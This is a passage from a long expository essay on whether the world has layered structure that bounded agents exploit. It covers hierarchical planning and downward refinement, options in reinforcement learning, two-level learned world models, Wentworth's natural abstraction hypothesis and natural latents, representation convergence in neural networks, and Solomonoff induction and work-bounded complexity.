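Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that an agent's competence at a limited set of tasks implies only that it has a partial model. They also tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that moved blocks on a table. A language model first ruled out actions that wouldn't work, such as grasping a block that was out of reach, and then predicted the results of the rest. This left fewer possibilities to search, and the robot earned more reward than it did with a full model. But in a test with three blocks and a limited amount of search, the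 robot failed badly when there were mistakes about which actions were possible, even when a perfect simulator predicted the results.

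## How much does planning at several levels save, and when does it go wrong?

Ruling out impossible actions gives a planner fewer choices at each step, but planning in larger steps can save far more because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With three choices at each of 12 steps, there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ sequences to check. If the planner knows which subgoals to reach after steps 4 and 8, it can plan each four-step stage separately, checking $3^4 = 81$ sequences per stage, or 243 in all. If it also has to find the subgoals, choosing among three candidates at each of the three stages adds another $3^3 = 27$ sequences, provided it can compare them without working out the steps in between.

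In 1987 the computer scientist Richard Korf showed that abstraction can reduce the work from exponential to linear in the length of the plan, as Montgomery and Durfee (1993) recount in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*. Without a hierarchy, doubling the length of the plan squares the number of sequences. With an ideal one, it only about doubles the work. (Montgomery and Durfee also showed that several agents working on different parts at once can reduce it to the logarithm of the length.)

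Getting all the way to linear takes more than two levels. Suppose that a planner fills in each step at one level with $k$ steps at the next, and has $b$ choices for each. With $n$ levels the finished plan has $k^n$ steps. In the ideal case, the model that Bacchus and Yang use in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives the number of sequences to check as

$$b^k\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1})$$

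The table uses three choices per step. In the last column, each step always expands into four.

| Steps in the plan | One level | Two levels | Two, three or four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 million | 405 | 405 |
| 64 | $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ | 59,049 | 1,701 |
| 256 | $1.4 \times 10^{122}$ | 732 million | 6,885 |

The argument in the first section required only one good level of summary. These figures are a reason for an agent that makes long plans to use several. With only two levels, the gaps between subgoals have to grow as the plan gets longer, and the work of filling them soon becomes too much. But not every problem has more levels to use. Bacchus and Yang note that each disc in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle can have its own level, while extra levels are harder to find in a problem about stacking blocks.

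The first column is also a rather weak baseline, since few planners check everything. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, found that the saving was exponential compared with a search that explores the whole space, but smaller compared with one that follows a single line of moves and backs up only when stuck.

### When the details don't fit the plan

All of this assumes that the planner can turn any abstract plan it chooses into a detailed one. Bacchus and Yang call this the *downward refinement property*: if the problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every abstract plan without going back to change it.

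Suppose a delivery driver plans to reach the depot, then the bridge, then the customer. Each stage has 81 possible routes, and the abstract plan ignores fuel. With a full tank, any route that completes a stage will do, so the driver needs to check at most $3 \times 81 = 243$ routes. With a nearly empty tank, a long route to the depot may leave too little fuel to reach the customer. The driver finds this out only when planning the last stage, and then has to try other routes for the earlier ones. In the worst case, the driver has to check all $81 \times 81 \times 81 = 531{,}441$ combinations, as many as with no subgoals. If none works, the driver also has to pick a different depot and start again.

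Fuel is an example of leakage, in which the way one stage is completed affects the next. The saving depends on this effect being very small, just as Simon's burglar needs each dial of the safe to click at its correct setting regardless of how the others are set. Some problems don't meet this condition. Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube has to undo subgoals it has already achieved.

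Bacchus and Yang also worked out what happens when only some abstract plans can be refined. Let $p$ be the probability that a plan at one level can be refined into a plan at the next. The table applies their formulas to a plan of 1,024 steps, with five levels, three choices per step and ten possible refinements of each abstract plan. It assumes that a solution exists and that the stages don't interact.

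| Chance that a plan can be refined | Expected number of sequences checked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 |
| 0.99 | 260,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 million |
| 0.6 | 3.8 million |
| 0.1 | 430,000 |
| 0.02 | 180,000 |

The search takes longest when $p$ is in the middle of its range. When $p$ is low, most bad plans fail almost immediately, so they waste little time. When $p$ is higher, a bad plan can pass several rounds of refinement before it fails. Even a 1 per cent failure rate makes the search about nine times as long. Still, every number in this table is tiny compared with $3^{1024}$, so in this model interacting stages lengthen the search far more than bad abstract plans do. In Bacchus and Yang's experiments with two planning programs, abstraction helped only if most abstract plans could be refined, and it sometimes made the search slower.

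The downward refinement property doesn't guarantee that a hierarchy makes planning more efficient either. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) constructed a problem that works like a stack of paired switches. In each pair, one switch moves only when both switches in the pair below are off, and the other moves only when both are on. The bottom pair moves freely. All the switches are off at the start, and the goal is to turn on the top pair.

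The efficient order is to flip the switch that needs the lower pair off, turn the lower pair on, and then flip the other switch, which takes one move per switch. In the opposite order, the planner must turn the lower pair on and then off again, and each of those changes requires turning the pair below it on and off too. With 40 switches, the efficient order takes 40 moves and the opposite order takes 2,097,150. The two hierarchies differ only in which switch of each pair the planner considers first, and both have the downward refinement property.

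Two programs for building hierarchies automatically could produce either order. A planner with no hierarchy could solve the problem efficiently using a simple rule of thumb. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that choosing the best of the hierarchies such a program allows is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Even in a world with usable levels, a bounded agent therefore has to find good ones, and it can't expect to find the best.

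### Actions that last many steps

An agent that learns by trial and error can save effort in a similar way. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced *options*, a precise version of the skills mentioned in the last section. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes an option as a rule for where it can start, a policy for what to do while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. For example, "leave the room" can start anywhere in the room, directs the agent to the door, and stops once the agent is outside. An agent that chooses among options might make one decision instead of fifty. This is *temporal abstraction*, and learning with it is called *hierarchical reinforcement learning*.

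The benefit depends on having few options. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives estimates of how much experience an agent needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. With $S$ states, $G$ goals, $A$ actions, $\Omega$ options that each last $n$ steps, and discount factor $\gamma$, they are

$$N_{\text{flat}} \propto \frac{SGA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2} \qquad N_{\text{hierarchy}} \propto \frac{SG\Omega}{(1-\gamma^n)^3\epsilon^2} + \frac{S\Omega A n^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

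In an example with 1,000 goals, four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and options that last ten steps, the hierarchical agent needs about 870 times less experience than the flat agent if four options are enough. This estimate ignores any difference in the constants. But if the hierarchical agent needs a separate option for every sequence of ten actions, it has about a million options and needs roughly 300 times more experience than the flat agent. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that state abstraction can further reduce the experience needed, because each level can ignore information that matters only to the other.

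We can learn little from such estimates about why hierarchy helps in practice, where the agent also has to learn its options. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested agents on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze or push blocks around. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

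Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. When it learned from rewards summed over three steps at a time, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on every task except the simple maze. Flat agents had evidently done worse mainly because they explored poorly. A robot that moves its joints at random stays roughly where it is, whereas one that walks to randomly chosen places covers much more of the maze. Flat agents also became competitive when they used exploration methods borrowed from hierarchical agents.

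That finding doesn't cover *offline* learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and does no exploring. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that offline learning benefits from a shorter horizon, meaning fewer decisions between the present and the reward. A hierarchy is one way to shorten it, but a flat agent can get part of the benefit by adding up rewards over several steps. Hierarchy therefore helps for at least two reasons, and flat agents can get some of both benefits without it.

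### Two speeds in a learned world model

Recent planners combine temporal abstraction with the learned summaries described in the last section. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a system with two world models. The slow model takes a short code that stands for a series of movements and predicts the situation at a later waypoint, up to a few seconds ahead on the real robot. The planner searches for codes that lead to the goal. The first predicted waypoint then becomes the target for the fast model, which works out individual movements. Both levels replan as new images arrive.

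| Task | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm, moving a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot arm, moving a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm, drawers | 30% | 70% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| The same, 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| The same, 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Longest routes through unfamiliar mazes | 44% | 83% |

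The flat planner can't move the cup because it chooses actions that make the scene look steadily more like the goal image, and picking something up requires moving away from the goal first. Its errors also accumulate on longer tasks. To predict two seconds ahead, the fast model needs up to 16 steps in a row, while the slow model needs one. The fast model was more accurate up to about a second ahead, and the slow model was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

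The hierarchy helped only when the slow planner searched over the short codes. When it searched over full lists of individual movements instead, success on the longest maze routes fell from 83 to 37 per cent, lower than with no hierarchy at all, because there were again too many options to search.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added a slow level to a smaller planner that was already trained, and success in the block-pushing task fell from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent when the goal was 50 steps away. The slow level was the main problem, because success rose to 73.3 per cent when the fast level received real future states from the recordings as subgoals. The slow planner had found codes unlike anything in its training data, for which its model wrongly predicted an excellent final result. Its waypoints were blurry and often impossible to reach.

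This is a failure of downward refinement in which the abstract plan looks perfect, and an example of a search finding the exceptions that a summary leaves out. Caselli and colleagues raised success to 48.7 per cent by keeping the planner close to codes from real recordings, and to 64.0 per cent by also having it commit to its first list of waypoints. But when the goal was 75 steps away, committing in advance succeeded less often than replanning along the way (22.0 against 32.7 per cent), presumably because the later waypoints were less reliable.

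HWM's two levels share one kind of summary. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained a system in which each level learns its own kind and predicts twice as far ahead as the level below. A simulated four-legged robot in a maze succeeded 18 per cent of the time with one level, 39 with two, 73 with three and 63 with four. The three-level system did nearly twice as well as a version whose levels all shared one kind of summary, so the gain didn't come only from taking longer steps.

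The higher levels retained the robot's location but gradually lost the position of its legs, although no one had specified what to discard. This happened only when some parts of the scene changed much faster than others. In the tasks that involved moving objects by hand or gripper, the fastest parts changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, and the higher levels discarded very little. Simon and Ando's theorem likewise requires a gap between fast and slow changes before averages can replace details.

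Zhang and colleagues also had failures. Planning at three levels worked badly for pushing the T-shaped block, probably because many recordings were too short to train the top level. When trained on varied videos of real robots, the system at first learned to represent the background, which was easy to predict, and left out the robot. They corrected this by also training it to infer which action led from one state to the next.

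### Do flat agents form a hierarchy of their own?

Many successful agents are not built to plan at several levels. MuZero searches one move at a time, and language models learn to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning while producing one token at a time. These agents could still have developed something like subgoals internally.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of agents that were visiting coloured locations in a particular order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. The data didn't include which location an agent was heading for. On the grid, a simple readout of the network's activity could still identify the current subgoal, and its estimate became more certain as the agent's movements provided more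 evidence.

Kobayashi and colleagues could also use the subgoals to control the network's behaviour. For each colour, they found a small adjustment to the middle of the network that made it head for that colour. By applying these adjustments in new orders, they got it to complete longer tasks than any in its training data. They then trained a second network, called a metacontroller, to find such adjustments without labels. It switched adjustments almost exactly when the real subgoal changed.

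This greatly helped the agent learn from rare rewards. In the final tasks, the agent got a single reward, and only after visiting every location in the right order. Choosing one action at a time, the pretrained network succeeded about once in a million attempts, so a standard reinforcement learning method had almost nothing to learn from and failed. When the agent instead learned which of the metacontroller's adjustments to use, it reached a high success rate. The method failed if the network and the metacontroller were trained together, because the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start.

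The flat learner started from the same pretrained network, but it kept reproducing familiar sequences instead of trying new combinations of subgoals. A network can therefore contain subgoals without using them to explore. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that they used small, controlled tasks. The agents the network imitated also already had subgoals, so the experiment shows that a network can recover a hierarchy from behaviour, which is easier than inventing one.

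There are signs that training can produce temporal abstraction when a task rewards it. Researchers found planning routines that unfolded over several steps in networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Those networks learned from playing the game and had no hierarchy built into their design. Another study found that language models plan ahead when they write rhyming poems, though they may have learned this from human writing. However, routines that last several steps are only one level above single moves.

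## Are the levels in the world or in the observer?

The network that Kobayashi and colleagues trained inferred which location an agent was heading for, although the data didn't include this. Perhaps the subgoals were in the agents' behaviour, and any good predictor would have found them. Or perhaps people build learners that divide things up much as people do. The same doubt applies to levels in general. A realist thinks that temperature, cells and traffic jams are there for any observer to find. Others think that the world can be summarised in endless ways, and that each kind of observer picks the ones that suit it.

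### What makes a pattern real?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a realist answer in *Real Patterns* (1991). Roughly, a pattern is real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than listing every detail. One of his examples is a picture of black and white stripes made of 900 dots, some of which have switched colour at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the stripes, which takes very little space, and then list the exceptions.

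| Share of dots that have switched | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

By this test, the stripes are real even if nobody has noticed them, until half the dots have switched and the picture is pure noise.

Real patterns are also useful for prediction. In Conway's Game of Life, a five-cell shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict, without updating any cells, that it will have moved 100 cells diagonally after 400 steps if nothing hits it.

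Dennett accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data. One might use a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few, and both could make money by betting on what comes next. Dennett thought there was no further fact that made one of them right. So the patterns are in the data, but the choice between them depends on how much each person can calculate and how much they lose when they are wrong. This leaves open whether very different observers would choose similar patterns.

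### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that they mostly would. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* has three parts:

1. The world has low-dimensional summaries. The information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people normally use, such as "tree" or "car".
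3. A wide variety of other minds would learn to use approximately the same ones.

The first part is close to what step 4 of the original argument requires. The third part is a much stronger claim, because an alien might predict the world well using summaries that no person would recognise.

A sealed box of gas provides the best case for the third part. Suppose someone wants to predict how fast one particular molecule will be moving tomorrow. Near-perfect knowledge of every molecule and an enormous computer would give the answer. But each collision magnifies any error, so measuring the molecules a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only a few collisions, or less than a billionth of a second. After that, the best available forecast is a standard spread of speeds that depends only on the temperature and the molecule's mass. A superintelligence would have to use the same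 forecast as a physics student, because more detail about the molecules doesn't help unless it is nearly complete.

This is convincing for a gas at equilibrium. Trees and windows are much messier, and Wentworth has spent several years looking for mathematics that would also cover them.

### What survives a long chain?

One early result was the *Telephone theorem*, named after the party game in which people whisper a message along a line. Let $X_0$ be the original message and $X_n$ what the $n$th person hears. If each person hears only the previous one, the sequence is a Markov chain, and nobody can have more information about the original than the person before them:

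$$I(X_0;X_1) \ge I(X_0;X_2) \ge I(X_0;X_3) \ge \dots \ge 0$$

As people whisper a message down a line, the information each person has about the original never rises and can't go below zero, so it has to level off. Far enough down the line, each whisper loses almost none of what remains. Neighbours there draw almost the same conclusions about the original message, and whatever they can still conclude is the information that survives.

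Suppose each person copies a card with two marks, each equally likely to be black or white. Everyone copies the first mark correctly but gets the second wrong one time in ten.

| Copies made | Bits known about the first mark | Bits known about the second mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Wentworth proposes that the physical world works like this line of people. The jitter of one atom in a gear has no detectable effect on the far side of the gear, but someone could work out the gear's rotation speed from any patch of it.

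The theorem proves much less than this, though, because it puts no limit on the size of the surviving summary. If everyone copies both marks perfectly, the theorem still holds, and the "summary" is the whole card. Wentworth cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, but later accepted that he had claimed too much.

The theorem also describes only the limit of an infinitely long chain, while most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing next to the gear, but noise would erase all information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. A later version of the theory, which looked for information repeated in many places, had a similar problem because it needed infinitely many variables. The world contains only finitely many windows, so that version did not clearly apply to the concept "window".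 Wentworth has said that he underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases.

Another gap is that mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to use. If each person in the line encrypted the message, all of it would survive, but it would be useless to anyone without the keys. Similarly, two minds could hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover this.

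The results also depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose the positions of two particles follow bell curves of equal width, with a correlation of 0.8. Each position then provides 0.74 bits of information about the other. But a physicist could also describe the pair by their average position and the distance between them, and these two quantities share no information. Wentworth replies that physics is local, so dividing the world into neighbouring patches of space and time is strongly preferred. That rules out many strange choices, but physicists routinely average the positions of distant objects.

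Wentworth also considers the hypothesis an empirical question, but two years after he announced a project to test it, there had been no major tests. He and a colleague had tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, but this basically didn't work. A smaller trial on a network that generates images went better, but he hadn't written it up.

### When must two observers share a concept?

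*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that holds for a finite number of variables and tolerates small errors. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden quantity, called a *latent*, but their latents may differ. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Bob's latent could work out hers, whichever latent Bob chooses.

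She can be sure of this exactly when her latent $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows $\Lambda$, learning one part provides no further information about the other, so $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0$.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, the temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of the gas. A thermometer in either chunk gives the same reading, and once that reading is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other.

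The proof starts from the requirement that Bob's latent account for everything the two parts have in common. Alice can work out her latent from either part, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latent must therefore determine it. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee this, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, and hers must be recoverable from each.

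Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the proof with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails won, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The winner is almost redundant, since seeing one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the other. The winner is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half, which is true of about 6 per cent of coins. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

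However, the winner isn't a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will usually have the same winner but very different batches. Two batches from the same coin share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winner accounts for less than one bit of that. Carol could get a better mediator by sorting coins into narrower ranges of bias, but then she would more often be unsure which range was right after seeing only one batch.

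| Equal ranges of bias | Uncertainty about the range after one batch (bits) | Shared information that the range leaves out (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

None of these choices makes both errors small. The data give Carol a strong reason to describe a coin by its bias, but no strong reason to round it to any particular precision. Dennett's two gamblers were in much the same position.

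The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. It also assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the problem of the two particles remains.

Redundancy is also a strict condition. Suppose that temperature affects both whether a bathroom mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. If the two nearly always go together, either one reveals almost everything the other could about the temperature, though neither reveals the exact temperature. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argued in 2025 that such cases always contain another summary, here something like "cold" or "not cold", that either observation nearly determines.

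That proof had a mistake. In August 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof that the errors of the new summary add up to at most 1,771 times those of the old one. Further work soon reduced the factor to 96. Even then, a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to 0.96 bits, so the bound is useless for a summary like "cold or not cold" that contains at most one bit. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the theorem far more useful.

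Describing a world with levels requires many summaries that fit together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with collections of latents, each of which helps to explain a particular set of observations. If two observers both organise their latents well enough, the latents in one collection should approximately match those in the other. *Research directions in condensation* explains that this works best when the latents operate at clearly different scales. For example, the position of a tree and the shape of one branch are easy to separate if an observer can locate the tree without looking at that branch, but not if the branch makes up half the tree.

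A random walk has no such gap between scales. Suppose two people each summarise a long walk by recording where the walker was at a few moments, then at moments between those, and so on. If they choose different moments, their records won't match one to one, but a few entries from one record are enough to estimate any entry in the other. The same problem arises for a magnet at its critical point, where how the summaries from two different renormalization methods relate is still an open question. Observers should therefore agree on levels when the scales are far apart, but when there is no gap they may divide much the same information into different levels.

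### Would another kind of observer find other levels?

Martín Soto argues in *Why does generalization work?* that a macrostate can seem important only to an observer that already cares about other macrostates. People track air pressure partly because extreme pressure kills them, but "a living person" is also a macrostate. Pressure is both easy for people to measure and dangerous to them because pressure and people are both coarse patterns in large numbers of molecules. The exact position of one electron is hard to measure, but it almost never affects whether someone lives. Any observer would therefore find the world regular in the ways that matter to it.

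Soto takes this further. A universe that looks like random noise to us might be full of patterns, including living ones, that group its microstates in ways we can't recognise. (*Abstractions are not Natural* also argues against Wentworth's hypothesis, from a slightly different angle.)

One reply is that arbitrary groupings take more information to use. Visible light runs from about 400 to 800 nanometres. If "red" means everything above 600, a crude instrument can usually detect it, and the answer takes one bit. If "red" means a scattered collection such as 402, 505 and 780, the instrument has to measure to the nearest nanometre, which means distinguishing 400 possibilities, or 8.6 bits, and erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The ordinary ordering of wavelengths is also part of how light interacts with matter. Even if 505 and 780 looked like neighbours to a different creature,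 a prism would still bend light of 505 and 506 nanometres almost equally, and light of 780 noticeably less.

Another reply is that an observer has to persist. Most groupings of microstates fail Kemeny and Snell's test, so the macrostates they define depend on details that keep changing, and a creature made of such macrostates could not maintain itself.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's row of letters and digits is an easy example of two unrelated sets of patterns in one world, but it is really two worlds side by side. *Homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, is a more interesting example. A simulated creature could live an orderly life inside such a calculation while anyone without the key saw only noise. Soto accepts this as an example, and it does show that order can be invisible from outside. However, the encrypted world runs on a computer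 that somebody had to build using ordinary levels, so it doesn't show that noise would contain such creatures if nobody had put them there.

With a long enough lookup table, someone could match any random sequence to the life of some observer. The table would then contain the whole life, and the sequence would contribute nothing. Soto answers that any limit on how complicated the matching may be is arbitrary. That may be right about what exists, but the limit isn't arbitrary for a bounded agent, because the agent has to store the table.

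Wentworth argues that observers have less choice than Soto suggests. Even someone who only wants to predict where one gas molecule will be later can't do better than pressure, temperature and volume, because chaos makes everything else they could measure useless. He concedes that these summaries depend on what the observer can sense, but he expects them to differ less between observers as minds become more general. People can't see infrared light, for example, so they built thermal cameras. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need has a good reason to learn many kinds of summary.

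Critics who share Wentworth's general hope suspect that any definition loose enough to include windows will also include a huge number of other things, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which of these it notices. Nobody has measured how much different minds would overlap in what they notice.

I think both sides are partly right, since they are mostly answering different questions.

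Whether a grouping passes Kemeny and Snell's test depends on the system, not the observer. But many groupings can pass, and an observer's senses, goals and memory affect which ones it uses.

### Have people noticed only the layered systems?

Simon suggested that complex systems without hierarchy may "escape our observation" because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. The levels that scientists find could then be real and still give a misleading picture of the world, since scientists may have missed the systems without levels.

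Suppose half of all complex systems are layered, and scientists understand 90 per cent of the layered ones but only 10 per cent of the rest. Then nine in ten of the systems they understand will be layered. Someone who judged the world by textbooks would greatly overestimate how common layers are.

This selection effect weakens the inference from "the systems we understand have levels" to "most systems have levels", and with it Simon's own claim that near-decomposability is common in nature. It doesn't cast doubt on the levels people have found. The gas laws, for example, work no matter how many other systems we can't analyze.

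People also notice some of the systems they fail to understand. Meteorologists know they can't forecast next month's storms, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could list the 16 rules for which they found no summary. A fair estimate of how common levels are would have to count such failures, but it would still miss any system that nobody had recognised as a system.

### Do neural networks arrive at the same summaries?

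If useful summaries exist in the world, separately trained learners should tend to find the same ones. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks find increasingly similar summaries as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains, treating images, text and brain activity as projections of the same underlying reality.

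Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language networks using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the other pictures that an image network represents as most similar to it and the captions that a language network represents as most similar to its caption, then counted how many matched. With the ten nearest neighbours, two unrelated networks would match on about 1 per cent by chance. Larger and better language models had more matches with image models.

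*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a spaniel might be any other dogs. In a collection of millions, they would be other spaniels in similar poses, and two networks could agree on which photographs show dogs without agreeing on which show spaniels in similar poses. The paper found that the match between networks collapses as the collection grows, unless the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions produced fine-grained agreement.

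Networks can also appear to agree by chance. If a network describes each of 100 pictures with 1,000 numbers, a simple linear formula can turn its descriptions into those of any other network, even if both are random, because there are more numbers than pictures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a similar concern, that some of the apparent agreement may come from larger networks having more room for accidental correlations.

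After correcting for this, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that image and language models still agree about how things relate to one another, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection. More capable models generally agree more. The agreement is much weaker under stricter tests that compare the distances between things.

Networks can also represent a question in similar ways but use that representation differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similar language models were to one another before and after they settled on an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.875 before to 0.274 after.

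*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what they are converging to. The finding most relevant to levels is that agreement is strongest for coarse structure. This fits the idea that broad categories are easy for any learner to find, while finer distinctions depend more on the learner.

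But networks could agree for reasons that have little to do with the world. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that the standard training method makes two networks of a simplified kind learn the same representation, up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and learn from different data. Most equally good solutions don't have this property, so the agreement comes from the training method and not from the task alone. They also identify at least six ways to break the agreement.

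The networks also share human-made data. People took the photographs, mostly of objects about their own size, and wrote the captions using concepts they already had. Two networks trained on this material might represent dogs similarly because people share a concept of them. The evidence therefore supports the second part of Wentworth's hypothesis better than the third. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also draws a modest conclusion, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

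Chess provides a partial answer to this objection. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and researchers later found many human chess concepts inside it. People and AlphaZero shared the rules of chess but not a set of examples, so the game must have favoured those concepts. Still, a shared task doesn't always lead to a shared solution. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on problems from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. The networks learned different representations even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order.

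## Is layered structure necessary for intelligence, or only helpful?

A capable agent in a world without levels would be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs them. Nobody has found a clear case, but several imaginary agents and a few real ones come close. Each avoids a different step of the original argument, which says that an agent too small to track its whole world has to predict from nearly closed summaries, meaning summaries whose future depends almost entirely on their own present state.

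### A predictor with no limits

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict any sequence, now called *Solomonoff induction*. In a simplified version for 0s and 1s, the predictor considers every computer program and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count more. It discards every program whose output doesn't match the digits so far, then guesses whichever next digit has more total weight among the remaining programs.

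Suppose that a program of $\ell$ bits really does produce the sequence. All the weights together start at no more than 1. Each wrong guess removes at least half of what remains, because the predictor always sides with the heavier half. But the true program always survives, so after $m$ wrong guesses

$$2^{-\ell} \le \text{remaining weight} \le 2^{-m}$$

and $m$ can't be more than $\ell$. If a cipher and its key fit into 5,000 bits, for example, this predictor will make at most 5,000 mistakes on the cipher's output, even if the output runs to a trillion digits. It needs no averages or levels to do this.

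Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea to an agent that acts. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes it as weighing every computable environment in the same way and choosing the actions that maximise expected reward, without accounting for the computation this takes. AIXI needs some regularity in its environment, since no predictor can beat chance on fair coin tosses, but that regularity doesn't have to be layered.

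AIXI isn't smaller than its world, so it doesn't face the problem that levels solve. It also can't be built, because no program can determine in general which other programs will ever produce an output. Hutter defined a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but even a length limit of 100 bits, roughly 12 letters of text, leaves more than $10^{30}$ programs. The argument for levels therefore has to be about bounded agents.

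### Short rules that take too long to follow

A short description of the world may not help a bounded agent. Sunehag points out that the rules of chess determine whether every endgame position is won, drawn or lost, but working out the full table of results takes a huge amount of computation. Sunehag calls a result *deep* if producing it from a description close to the shortest possible takes a lot of computation.

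Another of Sunehag's examples gives exact numbers for this trade-off. A short program accepts one string of $n$ binary digits and rejects all others, so "the string this program accepts" is a short description of that string. Suppose an agent can find the string only by testing candidates in order, and the right one comes last. A hint that supplies the first few digits shortens the search. For a string of 40 digits, the work is as follows.

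| Digits supplied by the hint | Candidates to test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | 1.1 billion |
| 20 | 1.0 million |
| 30 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1 |

The *work-bounded complexity* of a task is the length of the shortest hint that lets an agent finish within a budget of $w$ units of work. In this case it is

$$K(w) = n - \lfloor \log_2 w \rfloor$$

Doubling the number of tests an agent can run shortens the hint it needs by one binary digit, and a computer a thousand times faster shortens it by about ten. An agent that can run a million tests still needs to get 21 of the 40 digits from somewhere else, such as its senses, its memory or another agent.

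This is how much work one search procedure takes, and Sunehag notes that a different method might be much faster. A closed level often makes a faster method possible, as the count of molecules does in the Ehrenfest gas. But there can't always be such a method. Sunehag proves that for a broad class of systems, any limit on a system's work leaves some tasks that it can't complete within that limit, even though their answers can be described briefly. A world could therefore be perfectly regular and still be unpredictable to every agent small enough to live in it.

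### Worlds that are regular but flat

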